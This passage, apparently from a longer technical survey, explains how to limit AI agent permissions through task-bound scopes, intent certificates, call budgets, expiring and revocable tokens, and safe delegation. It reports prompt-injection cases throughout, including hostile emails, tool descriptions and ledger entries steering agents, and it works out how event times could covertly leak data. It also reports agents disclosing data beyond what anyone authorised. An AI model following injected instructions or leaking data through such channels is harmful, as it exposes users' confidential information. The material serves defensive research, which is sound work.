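A model deciding what to disclose can easily confuse what is useful for a task with what the recipient is allowed to see. *CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents this in agents that use skills, reusable packages of instructions and code. In one case, a user asks a recruiting agent to gather the relevant material about a job candidate, turn it into a document for a scheduling review, and submit it to an external workspace. One skill finds the material and another submits the document.

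The agent found material relevant to the task and submitted it to an external workspace. The submitted document included the candidate's role, team, hiring stage and recommended follow-up. No one had authorised the workspace to receive these details, and the user had explicitly told the agent not to treat relevance as proof of authorisation. Each skill worked correctly, but the agent failed because nothing passed the restrictions on the material from the skill that found it to the skill that sent it.

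With a reader set, the material's label would have listed the people allowed to read it, and the document would have inherited that label. Whatever the agent thought about relevance, the checker would have refused the submission because the external workspace wasn't on the list.

The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. They also ran 60 tasks designed to expose this kind of failure, as well as unauthorised changes and unauthorised code. Agents broke the rules in 41 tasks when they had several skills to combine and in 5 when they had only one. They completed 55 tasks under both conditions, so the difference wouldn't have been visible from completion counts alone.

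The researchers then built a guard that checks where data came from, who may receive it, and whether anyone has authorised the action. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model interprets ambiguous evidence. In 360 recruiting runs with added skills that made violations more likely, the guard reduced the share of runs with a violation from 65.28% to 6.67%. The share of legitimate tasks completed within the rules fell only from 66.67% to 65.00%. Data leaks were the hardest violations to stop and still occurred in 14 of the 120 runs that tested for them.

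## Permissions limited to the user's task

Suppose Maya's assistant sends Ben the summary and then sends the full report to Tom, the finance director, because an email in her inbox suggested that he was waiting for it. Tom works at the company and is allowed to read the report, so a list of permitted recipients and a set of permitted readers could both allow the message. But Maya only asked for a message to Ben and a meeting with him, and she may have reasons for not sending Tom the report yet.

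The checker can refuse this call only if it has a purpose-bound scope, which is a permission that is valid only for the task the user asked for and is narrower than the agent's standing access to the account.

### What account permissions allow

When Maya connects the assistant to her mailbox, her mail provider asks her to approve a set of permissions. Providers usually do this through OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account without seeing the password. The application receives a token instead, and each permission attached to the token is called a scope.

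Google's `gmail.send` scope and Microsoft's `Mail.Send` permission let an application send mail as the user. For calendars, Google's `calendar.events` and Microsoft's `Calendars.ReadWrite` let an application create and change events. None of the four restricts the recipient or the purpose. An assistant with `gmail.send` can write to Ben or to the stranger, regardless of what Maya asked it to do that day.

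*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares OAuth scopes with other kinds of access control and notes that scopes don't narrow for each request, hide unneeded tools from the model, or check what a call contains.

An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an application request more specific access by sending a structured description of what it wants, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated account. A mail provider could accept similar descriptions that name the recipient and the attachment. The standard doesn't define those fields, so the provider would have to define them and check them every time the application sent a message. Someone would still have to work out which recipient and attachment Maya's request calls for.

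*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes similar gaps in two other extensions. Token exchange lets a service swap a broad token for a narrower one but doesn't define what a task is. DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief can't use the token without the key. The proof that the sender holds the key covers a web request's address and method but not its contents, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had changed a message's recipient.

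### Access for a stated purpose

The idea of tying access to a purpose is much older than AI agents. As Lahjouji and Colaco explain, data protection law follows the principle that organisations should collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. Researchers proposed Hippocratic databases to build this principle into software by storing the permitted purposes and the person's consent with the data, and checking them at each access. Purpose-based access control, which works similarly, could let a clerk look up a customer's address to deliver a parcel but not to send advertising.

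These systems check a purpose that someone has declared. An employer can discipline a clerk who declares a false purpose, but an agent steered by a stranger's email could declare whatever purpose gets its tool call approved. The purpose that limits an agent's permissions therefore has to come from the user's request.

### From a request to a permission

Zhu and Wang describe a process for this, with a gateway between the agent and its tools:

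1. **Take the request from a trusted channel.** The gateway accepts only a message from the signed-in user. Attachments, emails, tool results, the assistant's earlier answers and its long-term memory can't authorise anything.
2. **Derive what the request needs.** Software or a language model lists the kinds of action, the objects and the limits, such as a date range or a recipient. The gateway stores these in a short-lived record called an intent certificate.
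3. **Intersect this with the standing permissions.** The task gets only what appears in both.
4. **Hide the other tools.** The model sees only the tools that the task needs.
5. **Check each call.** The gateway compares the action, the objects and the expected effect with the certificate.
6. **End the permission.** It expires after a set time, after a number of turns in the conversation, or when the action is complete.

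Hiding tools (the fourth step) doesn't replace checking calls (the fifth). In a small test with seven attacks or ambiguous requests, hiding tools still let two unsafe actions through, while checking the calls stopped all seven. A model that can see only the right tool can still call it with the wrong values. Hiding the other tools mainly reduces the number an attacker can target.

The third step can be written as:

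`Task permissions = Standing permissions ∩ Permissions derived from the request`

The task's permissions can therefore never exceed the standing ones, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the certificate. If Maya's company has blocked the assistant from sharing files, a certificate cannot give it permission to share them.

A certificate can obey this rule and still be broader than the user's request. Maya's standing permissions let the assistant write to anyone, so a certificate that allowed messages to anyone would obey the rule. Zhu and Wang therefore add two conditions. The certificate must be no broader than the request, and the gateway must not underestimate what a call will do. A gateway would break the second condition if it treated a mailing list as one recipient or overlooked who could read a calendar event.

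### The scope for Maya's request

The scope for Maya's message and meeting could look like this:

```
search:  Maya's inbox and calendar
open:    the public summary
send:    to ben@company.example, with no cc or bcc
         only attachment: the public summary
create:  a 30-minute event on Thursday
         only guest: ben@company.example
         only Maya and Ben can see the details
ends:    when both actions are complete, or after 30 minutes
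```

The assistant would have no tools for deleting mail, sharing files, editing contacts or opening web pages, because the task doesn't need them. It could still read the stranger's email while searching the inbox, but it couldn't open the full report or write to the stranger. The checker would also block the messages to Tom and Dana.

| Proposed call | Recipient list with Ben, Tom and Dana | Scope for this task |
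|---|---|---|
| Message to Ben with the public summary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Message to Ben with the full report attached | Allowed | Refused |
| Message to Tom with the full report | Allowed | Refused |
| Message to Ben with a confidential figure in the body | Allowed | Allowed |
| Private meeting with Ben on Friday | Allowed | Refused |

The fourth row shows why the assistant would still need information-flow labels. The scope prevents the assistant from opening the report, but an email in Maya's inbox could quote a figure from it, and the scope doesn't control what the assistant writes in the body.

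Before the task starts, it must also be clear which Ben, which file and which Thursday Maya means. A directory lookup can provide Ben's address. The scope should record the attachment's unique ID, since another file could have the same name. If there are two public summaries, the assistant should ask Maya which one she wants.

### How well the process worked in tests

Zhu and Wang tested their process on top of OpenPort, an existing gateway design that checks standing permissions and turns many changes into drafts for a person to review. They first ran 176 synthetic tasks without a language model. Of these, 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. In the main comparison, they wrote the correct certificate for each task themselves.

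On a combined measure, all 74 attacks and ambiguous requests counted as failures under OpenPort alone, and none did with the correct certificates. But the measure counted a failure whenever the model could see a risky tool it didn't need, and neither setup carried out any unsafe actions. The test shows that the gateway can enforce a correct certificate, but not that certificates prevented harm OpenPort would have allowed.

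Language models often fail to produce a correct certificate. In a separate test, three open-weight models each read 55 requests and identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact objects only 18% to 58% of the time. For Maya, such a model would usually identify that she wanted to send something, but often fail to limit the permission to the right file.

The researchers then had the same three models write certificates and propose calls in 306 end-to-end trials, with each model attempting 34 tasks three times. The gateway carried out no unsafe actions in the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, at a rate of 9% to 27% depending on the model. Of these, 24 contained a larger amount than the user had requested, because the certificate's limits were missing or too weak. In the other 16, a malicious tool description led the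 model to propose something that looked like an ordinary new record.

Zhu and Wang call this unsafe accepted authority. A draft hasn't harmed anyone yet, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them into approving it. The equivalent for Maya would be a draft addressed to the stranger, one click away from being sent.

The system took no unsafe actions, but this result is less impressive because it also didn't complete any of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It produced a draft in 36 of them, and in another 67 the model proposed a call with the wrong format or values. The researchers also didn't run the same trials with OpenPort alone, so nobody can tell how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe actions.

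To see whether stricter limits would remove the unsafe drafts, Zhu and Wang applied new rules to the recorded trials. Requiring clear limits in each certificate reduced the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15. Converting the models' different field names to a standard form and applying a stricter check removed the rest. But the number of legitimate trials that produced a draft fell from 36 (33%) to 15 (14%). The researchers wrote these rules after examining the failures and didn't run any new trials, so the rules may work less well on other tasks.

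### Who should write the scope?

A developer or administrator can set permissions in advance for a recurring task. Silverlock proposes task templates that list the permitted data, actions and destinations. When a task starts, the system allows only what is permitted by both the template and the permissions of the person who started it, so a company needs one policy per kind of task instead of one per run.

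Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to a chat channel. The template sets a ten-minute limit, fixes the channel, and restricts the summary to a status and some totals, with no free text. An attacker has planted an instruction in a ledger entry telling the agent to attach the account history to a support case with the processor. The template alone wouldn't stop this, because it lets the agent open support cases, which it needs to do some nights. Silverlock therefore adds a rule that removes permission to open support cases for the rest of the task once the agent has read protected data.

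This is a design without measurements. It suits a nightly job better than a personal assistant. A template for sending a file to a colleague could cover part of Maya's request, but someone would have to choose the template and fill in Ben's name and the file. Maya could do that in a form, but if she types a sentence instead, a language model probably has to interpret it.

**A model that reads the request** can set permissions for tasks that nobody planned for. Conseca, the system by Tsai and Bagdasarian described earlier, gives the model email addresses and file names as trusted context, but not the contents of emails. In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The model's policy lets the agent send mail from Alice's address to the company's domain if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete any mail.

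The policy is broader than the request because it lets the agent write to any colleague, not just those who sent urgent emails. Its explanation describes a narrower rule, that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses. The pattern in the published example also lacks a marker for the end of the address, so it has the domain-matching weakness described earlier. Anyone who approved the policy after reading only the explanation would miss both problems. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that explanations match the rules.

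Their agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 tasks with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and 14.0 with no policy. It completed none with a fixed policy that banned every change, because all the tasks required a change. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, so these are early results.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments, and ordinary code refuses any call that no rule allows. This first policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. An administrator can add fixed rules that the model's policy can't override.

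Progent can also change the policy during the task, as the agent learns more. The model that proposes a change may have read untrusted text, so Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of rules allows anything that another doesn't. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed new policy, the test is:

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

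Progent automatically applies a new policy if it adds no permissions. Any expansion needs approval. An attacker who misleads the model can therefore trigger a request for more permissions, but can't make Progent grant them without approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its restrictions when it updates them. The solver addresses this only if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues let users choose automatic approval, and used it themselves in most of their tests to simulate a careless user. They also acknowledge that an ambiguous request may make the policy too broad from the start. Progent checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't stop a leak through an image in an answer, as in EchoLeak.

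**The acting agent** could write its own scope by stating a purpose whenever it needs a permission. This is the weakest option, because the agent has read the stranger's email. If the email convinced it that Tom needs the report for the review, the agent would give that as its purpose. Even a sincere explanation wouldn't show that Tom needs the report. Silverlock therefore sets the scope before the agent starts and lets the agent ask only for a narrower one. A separate model can still misread Maya's request, but if it reads only her words and other trusted information, the stranger can't influence it.

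### How much a scope adds to a list of tools

A simpler control would list the tools a task needs without restricting their arguments. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how much more protection a scope provides than such a list. Before each AgentDojo task, a language model read the user's request and the tool descriptions, then wrote a plan specifying the permitted tools, any argument values the request determined, and the necessary order of steps.

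Shavit applied these plans to recorded runs of an older agent, GPT-4o. The table shows the results for 76 tasks as he added each kind of check. Blocked calls either used a tool outside the plan or came too early. Flagged calls broke a softer rule, such as a limit on an argument, and the system could refuse them or send them for review.

| What the checker enforces | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call | Legitimate tasks with any blocked or flagged call |
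|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Permitted tools, arguments and order, with minor extra checks | 3.3% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection. Limits on arguments then stopped almost half of the remaining attacks, but doubled the share of legitimate tasks in which someone would have to review a call. Requiring steps to follow a fixed order stopped few additional attacks and blocked many more legitimate tasks, so it doesn't seem worthwhile.

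One reason the argument limits didn't achieve more is that 61% of the steps in the plans had none. A request often doesn't determine the value, for instance when the agent has to look up an address first. Also, a list of tools is enough to stop many of the attacks in AgentDojo. It wouldn't stop the stranger's attack, which uses the same tool as Maya's own message. The benefit of a scope therefore depends heavily on the task and is probably greatest for an assistant that sends mail all day.

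Shavit also tried letting the agent read the user's own mail, files and calendar without checks. When tools and arguments were limited, this reduced the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. The success rate for harmful steps, meaning those that change something or send data out, stayed at 4.3%. Opening web pages still needed checks, because a web address can carry data out.

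Letting the assistant read files without checks is convenient, but it would weaken Maya's scope. The assistant could open the full report and copy a figure into its message to Ben, and the message would still have the correct address and attachment. A better compromise would be to leave ordinary searches unchecked but restrict confidential files.

Shavit acknowledges that these results have serious limits. Replaying old runs can't show whether an agent would find another route after a refusal, or whether it would recover and finish the task. In a live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the undefended agent followed the injected instructions in none of 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks for a scope to prevent. He also didn't test attackers who knew about the checks.

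Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which a model picks the tools in advance. In real runs on the same 76 tasks, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Developers who can't yet write reliable scopes could therefore start with a list of allowed tools and limit the arguments for the few that send or share data.

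### Vague, changing and multi-step requests

Maya names a person, a file and a day in her request. If she had written "let the right people know about the review", the scope writer would have to guess the recipients, leave them open or ask her. Zhu and Wang's gateway is supposed to prompt the user when confidence in its interpretation is low, and never fall back on the standing permissions. In their 176-task test, the correct certificates led to such prompts in about 14% of legitimate tasks. Naming the recipients would take Maya a few seconds, whereas leaving them open would give the stranger another chance.

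A request can also change while the assistant is working. If Maya writes "add Tom to the meeting", her instruction can justify a new permission. If Ben replies "can Tom join us?", the request comes from untrusted content, so the assistant can ask Maya about it but can't expand its permissions based on Ben's email alone.

Progent would expand the current policy after someone approves the change. Silverlock would start a new task in a separate environment, because the old environment may contain confidential data or hostile text that could cause the agent to misuse the wider permission. Silverlock's approach is safer, but the new task has to load any data it still needs, along with the restrictions on that data.

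For tasks with several steps, Zhu and Wang recommend separate permissions. If Maya asks the assistant to find out who reviewed last year's report and send them the new summary, the first permission would let it search her files and show her the names. Once she had confirmed them, a second permission would let it write to those people. A single permission for the whole task could not name the recipients in advance, so anyone who could edit the old report could add one. The drawback of separate permissions is that Maya has to respond halfway through.

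The hardest requests are those that let someone else decide what the agent should do, such as "do what my manager's email asks". Conseca's policy writer can't read the email, so it can't predict which actions the task will need. In the test described earlier, Conseca allowed an attacker's forwarding instruction when given this kind of request.

Shi and colleagues use a similar request to show how Progent handles new information. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy only lets it search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes expanding the policy to let the agent read mail, look up the account and send Slack messages. After approval, the agent looks up the account name, and Progent automatically narrows the Slack permission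 to that account. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this misleads the model into requesting permission to send email, the solver detects that this would expand the policy again, and the approver can deny the request.

In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so users might not have to approve many. In the Slack example, however, the user approves messages to any account before the lookup supplies the recipient. If an attacker had tampered with the lookup, Progent would have narrowed the permission to the attacker's account without asking the user, because allowing one recipient is narrower than allowing all of them. It would be safer for the user to approve the lookup first, and the Slack message only after seeing which account will receive it.

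## Call limits, expiry and delegation

The scope for Maya's request permits a message to Ben with the public summary attached. If the checker only compared each call with that scope, it would allow the same message every time the assistant proposed it, and an injected instruction could fill Ben's inbox with copies. A call budget prevents this by limiting how many times the agent may use a capability. Maya's request needs a budget of one message and one event.

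A call budget limits how many calls an agent can make, but not what each call discloses. One permitted message can send the stranger the whole report. The budget also can't distinguish Maya's calls from an attacker's. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a scenario with three malicious calls. The full system blocked all three and completed the legitimate work, while a version that limited only how long permissions lasted and how many calls could be made accepted eight calls before its budget ran out.

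### What a budget should count

A limit on calls doesn't stop mass mailing, because one call to `send_message` can contain 50 addresses. That call should count as 50 disclosures against the budget. Agenra, the permission language described earlier, deducts one unit for every entry in the recipient list, even if two entries are the same address, so a budget of one would block the message.

The count is only as accurate as the tool's description. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool without listing all its effects, the checker allowed a deletion that the description left out.

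Limiting the number of recipients doesn't limit how much data an agent sends, so a budget for mail should also limit attachments and bytes. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) represents a budget as a list of separate amounts, which can include money, paid calls and disclosures to a particular recipient. An agent can't exchange one for another without separate permission, so it couldn't give up an unused attachment to add a recipient.

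| What the checker counts | What a limit of this kind stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Repeated messages | One message to 50 people |
| Recipients | Mass mailing | The full report to one person |
| Attachments and bytes | Large files and whole folders | A password or a single figure |

Many agent budgets measure resource use, not disclosure. *Concordat* (2026), for instance, tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars. Such limits keep a runaway agent from running up a large bill, but they do little to stop it from leaking a password, because sending one message costs almost nothing.

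### How much an event time can reveal

A call with no free text can still carry information if the agent can choose among permitted values. Suppose an outsider can see when Maya is busy but not what her events are about. The recipient rule described earlier only tests who can read the details, so it would allow a private event at any time. A steered assistant could then send the outsider information by choosing the time according to a code the outsider knows.

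The most that a program can leak through its output is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, as *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves. A week has 7 × 48 = 336 half-hour slots, so one event can carry at most:

`log₂(336) ≈ 8.4 bits`

One calendar event can carry about 8.4 bits, which is enough to identify which of 300 employees the company plans to dismiss. A 16-digit account number has 10¹⁶ possible values and needs about 53 bits. If the outsider sees the order in which the events appear, the assistant would need seven events to disclose the number, since 7 × 8.4 is almost 59 bits. If the outsider sees only the finished calendar, seven different slots carry about 46 bits, and the assistant would need nine.

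A budget of one event therefore prevents this leak within a single task. But if the budget resets with each task, the assistant could add one event per task until it had sent the full number. The checker should also limit visible events over a longer period, such as a week.

These figures are maximums, and accidental leaks are usually far smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. Its answer reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, but it could reveal a full bit if both answers were equally likely. The maximum is the right measure for a steered assistant because the attacker designs the encoding.

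The assistant can leak less information through a calendar event when it has fewer choices. Maya asked for Thursday, which leaves 48 half-hour slots, enough to encode 5.6 bits. Limiting the meeting to an eight-hour working day leaves 16 slots, or 4 bits, and if Maya picks the time herself, the assistant can't encode anything in it. Letting the assistant choose among four meeting lengths would add 2 bits. A one-megabyte attachment holds 8 million bits, so developers should restrict attachments and message text before event times.

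### How Agenra charges a budget

Each permission in Agenra has a quota of one unless the policy specifies another number. The user's permissions and the application's limits have separate counters, so if Maya allows two messages but her company's application allows one, the checker blocks the second.

Agenra counts each call against the quota before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails. This is strict, but a call that returns an error may still have taken effect. For example, the mail server may have sent the message and then lost its connection before replying.

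When several permissions match a call, Agenra counts it against the first one in the policy's order that has uses left. Each permission has its own counter, so two overlapping permissions that each allow one message together allow two.

With this way of counting calls, loosening a policy can break a task that used to work. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists the permission to delete B first, then the permission to delete A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object.

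| Calls the agent makes | Original policy | After widening the first permission |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | Deletion of B refused |
| Delete A twice | Second deletion refused | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can also delete A twice, which the original policy prevented. Similarly, if the agent had permission to send one message to Tom and one to Ben, and an administrator widened Tom's permission to cover both men, a message to Ben could use it up and leave the agent unable to write to Tom.

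A better rule for choosing which permission to use wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose two permissions each allow one call, the first for A or B and the second for A or C, and the agent first asks for A. Counting that call against the first permission blocks a later call for B, and counting it against the second blocks a later call for C. The checker can't determine which permission to use without knowing what the agent will do next.

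Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a tool that checks a policy change before anyone installs it. The tool tries to show that whenever the old policy would allow a call and count it against a quota, the new policy would too. If it succeeds, every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. Raising a quota always passes, as does adding a permission at the end of the list or swapping two permissions that never match the same call.

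The researchers tested the tool on 51 policy changes, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. It certified all 21 changes that kept existing workflows working and none of the 30 that broke one. Checking a change typically took about a tenth of a second. The researchers wrote the 51 changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often developers break workflows in practice.

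A certified change can still be unsafe. In an application that sends a report to one person, raising the lookup quota from one to two let the agent check the address again, while raising the send quota let it send a second time. Both changes kept every existing workflow. The tool can confirm that a higher limit won't interrupt Maya's work, but someone has to decide whether the extra message is acceptable.

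### Signed tokens that expire

AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's system, puts a permission into a signed token. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for it. If it issues one, the agent presents the token to a gateway, which checks it before running the tool. The table shows the main fields, with values from a grant that lets a banking agent send money.

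| Field | What it controls | Banking grant |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The kind of operation | Write |
| Resource | What the operation may affect | Bank transfers |
| Declared intent | The purpose the agent gives for the call | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| Session | The run of the agent in which the token is valid | The current session |
| Expiry | When the gateway stops accepting the token | 30 seconds after issue |
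| Budget | How many calls the token covers | One |

The signature prevents the agent from altering these fields. The token contains only the starting budget, so the gateway keeps the running count. It also checks that the token hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent presenting it is the one that received it.

The declared intent is the weakest field, because the model supplies it and a misled agent can pick any purpose on the grant's list. It only stops the agent from using a token for a purpose unrelated to the one it was issued for.

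The grant protects the recipient more strongly by marking it as an argument that needs trusted support. AgentCap records the values that appear in the user's request and other trusted fields and, separately, those in untrusted text. It refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. The policy's author has to mark every such argument and label every untrusted field, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy omitted one.

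A recipient named in both the user's request and the hostile text would pass the check. If Maya asked the assistant to write to Dana and the stranger's email did too, the checker would accept Dana's address for either message. A limit of one message would let only the first go out. If the stranger's message went first, the checker would then refuse the one Maya wanted.

A one-use token also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts only once, because the agent can ask for another. None of AgentCap's seven conditions for issuing a token depends on how many the agent has already received. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) closes this gap by keeping one lasting record for each combination of an approved action and a user's confirmation. The record has a fixed number of uses. If the agent asks again, even in a new session, it gets the same record with its remaining uses.

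### Ending a permission when it is no longer needed

A time limit is a rough guess at how long a task will take. Maya's scope lasts up to 30 minutes, but the assistant may finish with a particular file after two minutes. If it then reads a hostile email, the attacker can still use the permission for that file. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this problem lingering authority. *Lingering Authority* describes PORTICO, a system that ends temporary permissions when the step that required them is complete.

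PORTICO controls coding agents. In one example, an agent is changing a timeout setting and needs temporary access to a second source file. The task's policy already allows the agent to request this access, so PORTICO grants it and gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use it.

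The signal that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source. PORTICO accepts the result of a test it started itself, an event from the software managing the workflow, or an authenticated human decision. It ignores model output reporting that the step is complete. For Maya's message to Ben, the signal could be the mail server's confirmation that it has accepted the message.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs of one test without exceeding the task's scope. When the agent tried to reread a file afterwards, PORTICO refused and the other version allowed it in every run. In six other cases, a live model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter a code repository or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while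 all six succeeded with the version that never revoked permissions.

These tests were designed to provoke the reuse, so they confirm that revocation works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. Closing permissions also interrupted legitimate work. On tasks from real code repositories, agents using PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with 42 of 42 without revocation. Some policies closed a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and some agents never asked for a new one.

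Revoking access to a file also doesn't remove its text from the assistant's context. If the assistant has already read the full report, it can still copy a figure into a permitted message. Information-flow labels have to cover that case.

AgentCap can revoke permissions when an agent's behaviour looks suspicious. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. A refused call or other anomaly cuts the score by 30%, and each normal result raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After two anomalies the agent loses its write permissions, and after three the system isolates it.

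This could contain a hijacked agent quickly, but it also penalizes honest mistakes heavily. The banking grant requires a score of at least 0.8. Under these formulas, one refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need about 79 normal results before it could make a payment again. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt Maya's work could do so by provoking refusals.

### Passing permissions to other agents

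Some assistants divide a task among several agents. One might find the public summary, another arrange the meeting, and a coordinator combine their work. If every agent had the coordinator's permissions, an attacker who misled any one agent could use all of those permissions. Attenuation avoids this by letting an agent narrow a permission, but never widen it, before passing it on.

*AIP* (2026) traces the technique for such tokens to macaroons, a 2014 format that lets holders add restrictions themselves. Only the issuing server can narrow an ordinary OAuth token. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a coordinator restricts a macaroon to project data and passes it to a manager agent, which adds a read-only restriction before passing it to a database agent. Neither has to contact a server to add its restriction.

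AgentCap allows delegation only if the new token meets five conditions:

`a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d`

A delegated AgentCap token must keep the same action a and resource r. Its budget b can stay the same or shrink, its expiry time e can stay the same or be earlier, and its number of further delegations d must fall. Unlike the macaroon in the example, it can't be narrowed to cover less data. If the coordinator's token covered messages to Ben and Tom, the coordinator couldn't pass on a token for Ben alone.

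Before accepting a delegated token, the gateway checks every link back to the original token, so revoking a token also disables any derived from it. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or use it in an unrelated session.

Attenuating a sub-agent's permissions doesn't stop it from misleading a more powerful agent. In Nassi and colleagues' attack on Gemini, the orchestrator opened the browser with its own permission, so narrowing the calendar agent's permissions would not have prevented this. An orchestrator has to treat text from a sub-agent that has read untrusted content as untrusted too.

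### Splitting a budget among agents

Suppose the coordinator may send one message and gives each of two sub-agents a token for one message. Neither token allows more than the coordinator's own, but together they allow two messages. AgentCap's rule compares each token only with its parent, so the gateway would also have to count both sub-agents' calls against the parent's limit.

The alternative is to divide the budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the sub-agents' allowances to add up to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) includes the parent's own use in the sum:

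`Parent's use + Sum of sub-agents' budgets ≤ Parent's budget`

*Concordat* enforces call limits during delegation by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus five calls raised the parent's allowance by five. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Agents that share a payment limit can exceed it when a reply goes missing, even if the system's arithmetic is correct. Zhu and Wang describe a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the system assumes A has failed and returns A's allowance to the coordinator. The coordinator gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments when only two were allowed.

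Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a unit unavailable for as long as its outcome is uncertain. The system records where every unit is, and the total must always match the number it originally issued:

`Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued`

A's unit would be quarantined, meaning that the request has gone out but nobody knows the result. The unit becomes committed if the payment is confirmed. It becomes available again only if there is reliable proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later, and a timeout alone isn't enough. If neither confirmation nor proof ever arrives, the system can mark the unit as forfeited.

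The same records also prevent a third agent from counting a unit twice if two agents both pass it on, and they limit agents that lose contact with one another to spending the units they already hold. Otherwise, two agents that can't communicate might spend the same unit. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, and the agents stayed within budget in every case they tried. They didn't test it with live language models or in a deployed product.

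### Retries and calls made at the same time

Maya's assistant faces the missing-reply problem even when it works alone. If the mail server doesn't respond, a second attempt might send Ben a duplicate, but not retrying might leave him without the summary. Agenra allows the second attempt only if the quota permits it. Dyad, an AI app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead refunds a user's message quota when a message fails. A refund is reasonable if the failure is certain, but if the reply is only missing, it could allow an extra message.

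*AID-Guard* (2026) offers a better way to retry. It saves a record of the request before sending it, and never treats a missing response as proof that nothing happened. Instead, it either looks up the final result or resends exactly the same request with the same identifier. A service that recognises the identifier can return the earlier result without acting twice, but a mail service that ignores it would send the message again.

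Calls made at the same time create a similar risk. If the checker looks up the remaining budget for two messages before deducting either, both will appear to fit a budget of one. The checker must check and deduct in a single step that no other call can interrupt. Agenra processes one call at a time, and its proofs assume this. Santos-Grueiro adds that a system running calls in parallel must check the permission again immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, a call that passed the check just before a revocation could still take effect afterward.

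The assistant could first look for Maya's message in her sent mail. If it were still unclear whether the message went out, the assistant could tell her that Ben may not have received the summary and let her decide whether to resend it.

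## Drafts and user approval

Rules can't settle some questions, such as whether an invoice from an unknown address comes from a real new supplier. Several of the controls described so far leave these questions to Maya. Asking her helps only if she can see what the assistant is about to do and the assistant then does exactly what she approved.

### Ways to involve the user

In the strictest arrangement, the assistant can write drafts but can't send them. Maya opens each draft in her mail program, changes it if she wants to, and sends it herself. The assistant must have no access to `send_message`, because a misled agent with both tools can write a draft and send it. Maya's team may be able to read a calendar event even if it has no guests, so the assistant should keep a proposed event outside her shared calendar until she accepts it.

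Maya could also let the assistant prepare a complete call, which the checker holds until she confirms it. This takes her less time, but she can judge only what the confirmation screen shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of this in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one where the user just confirms the action and another where the user can change the values or add context before the action runs.

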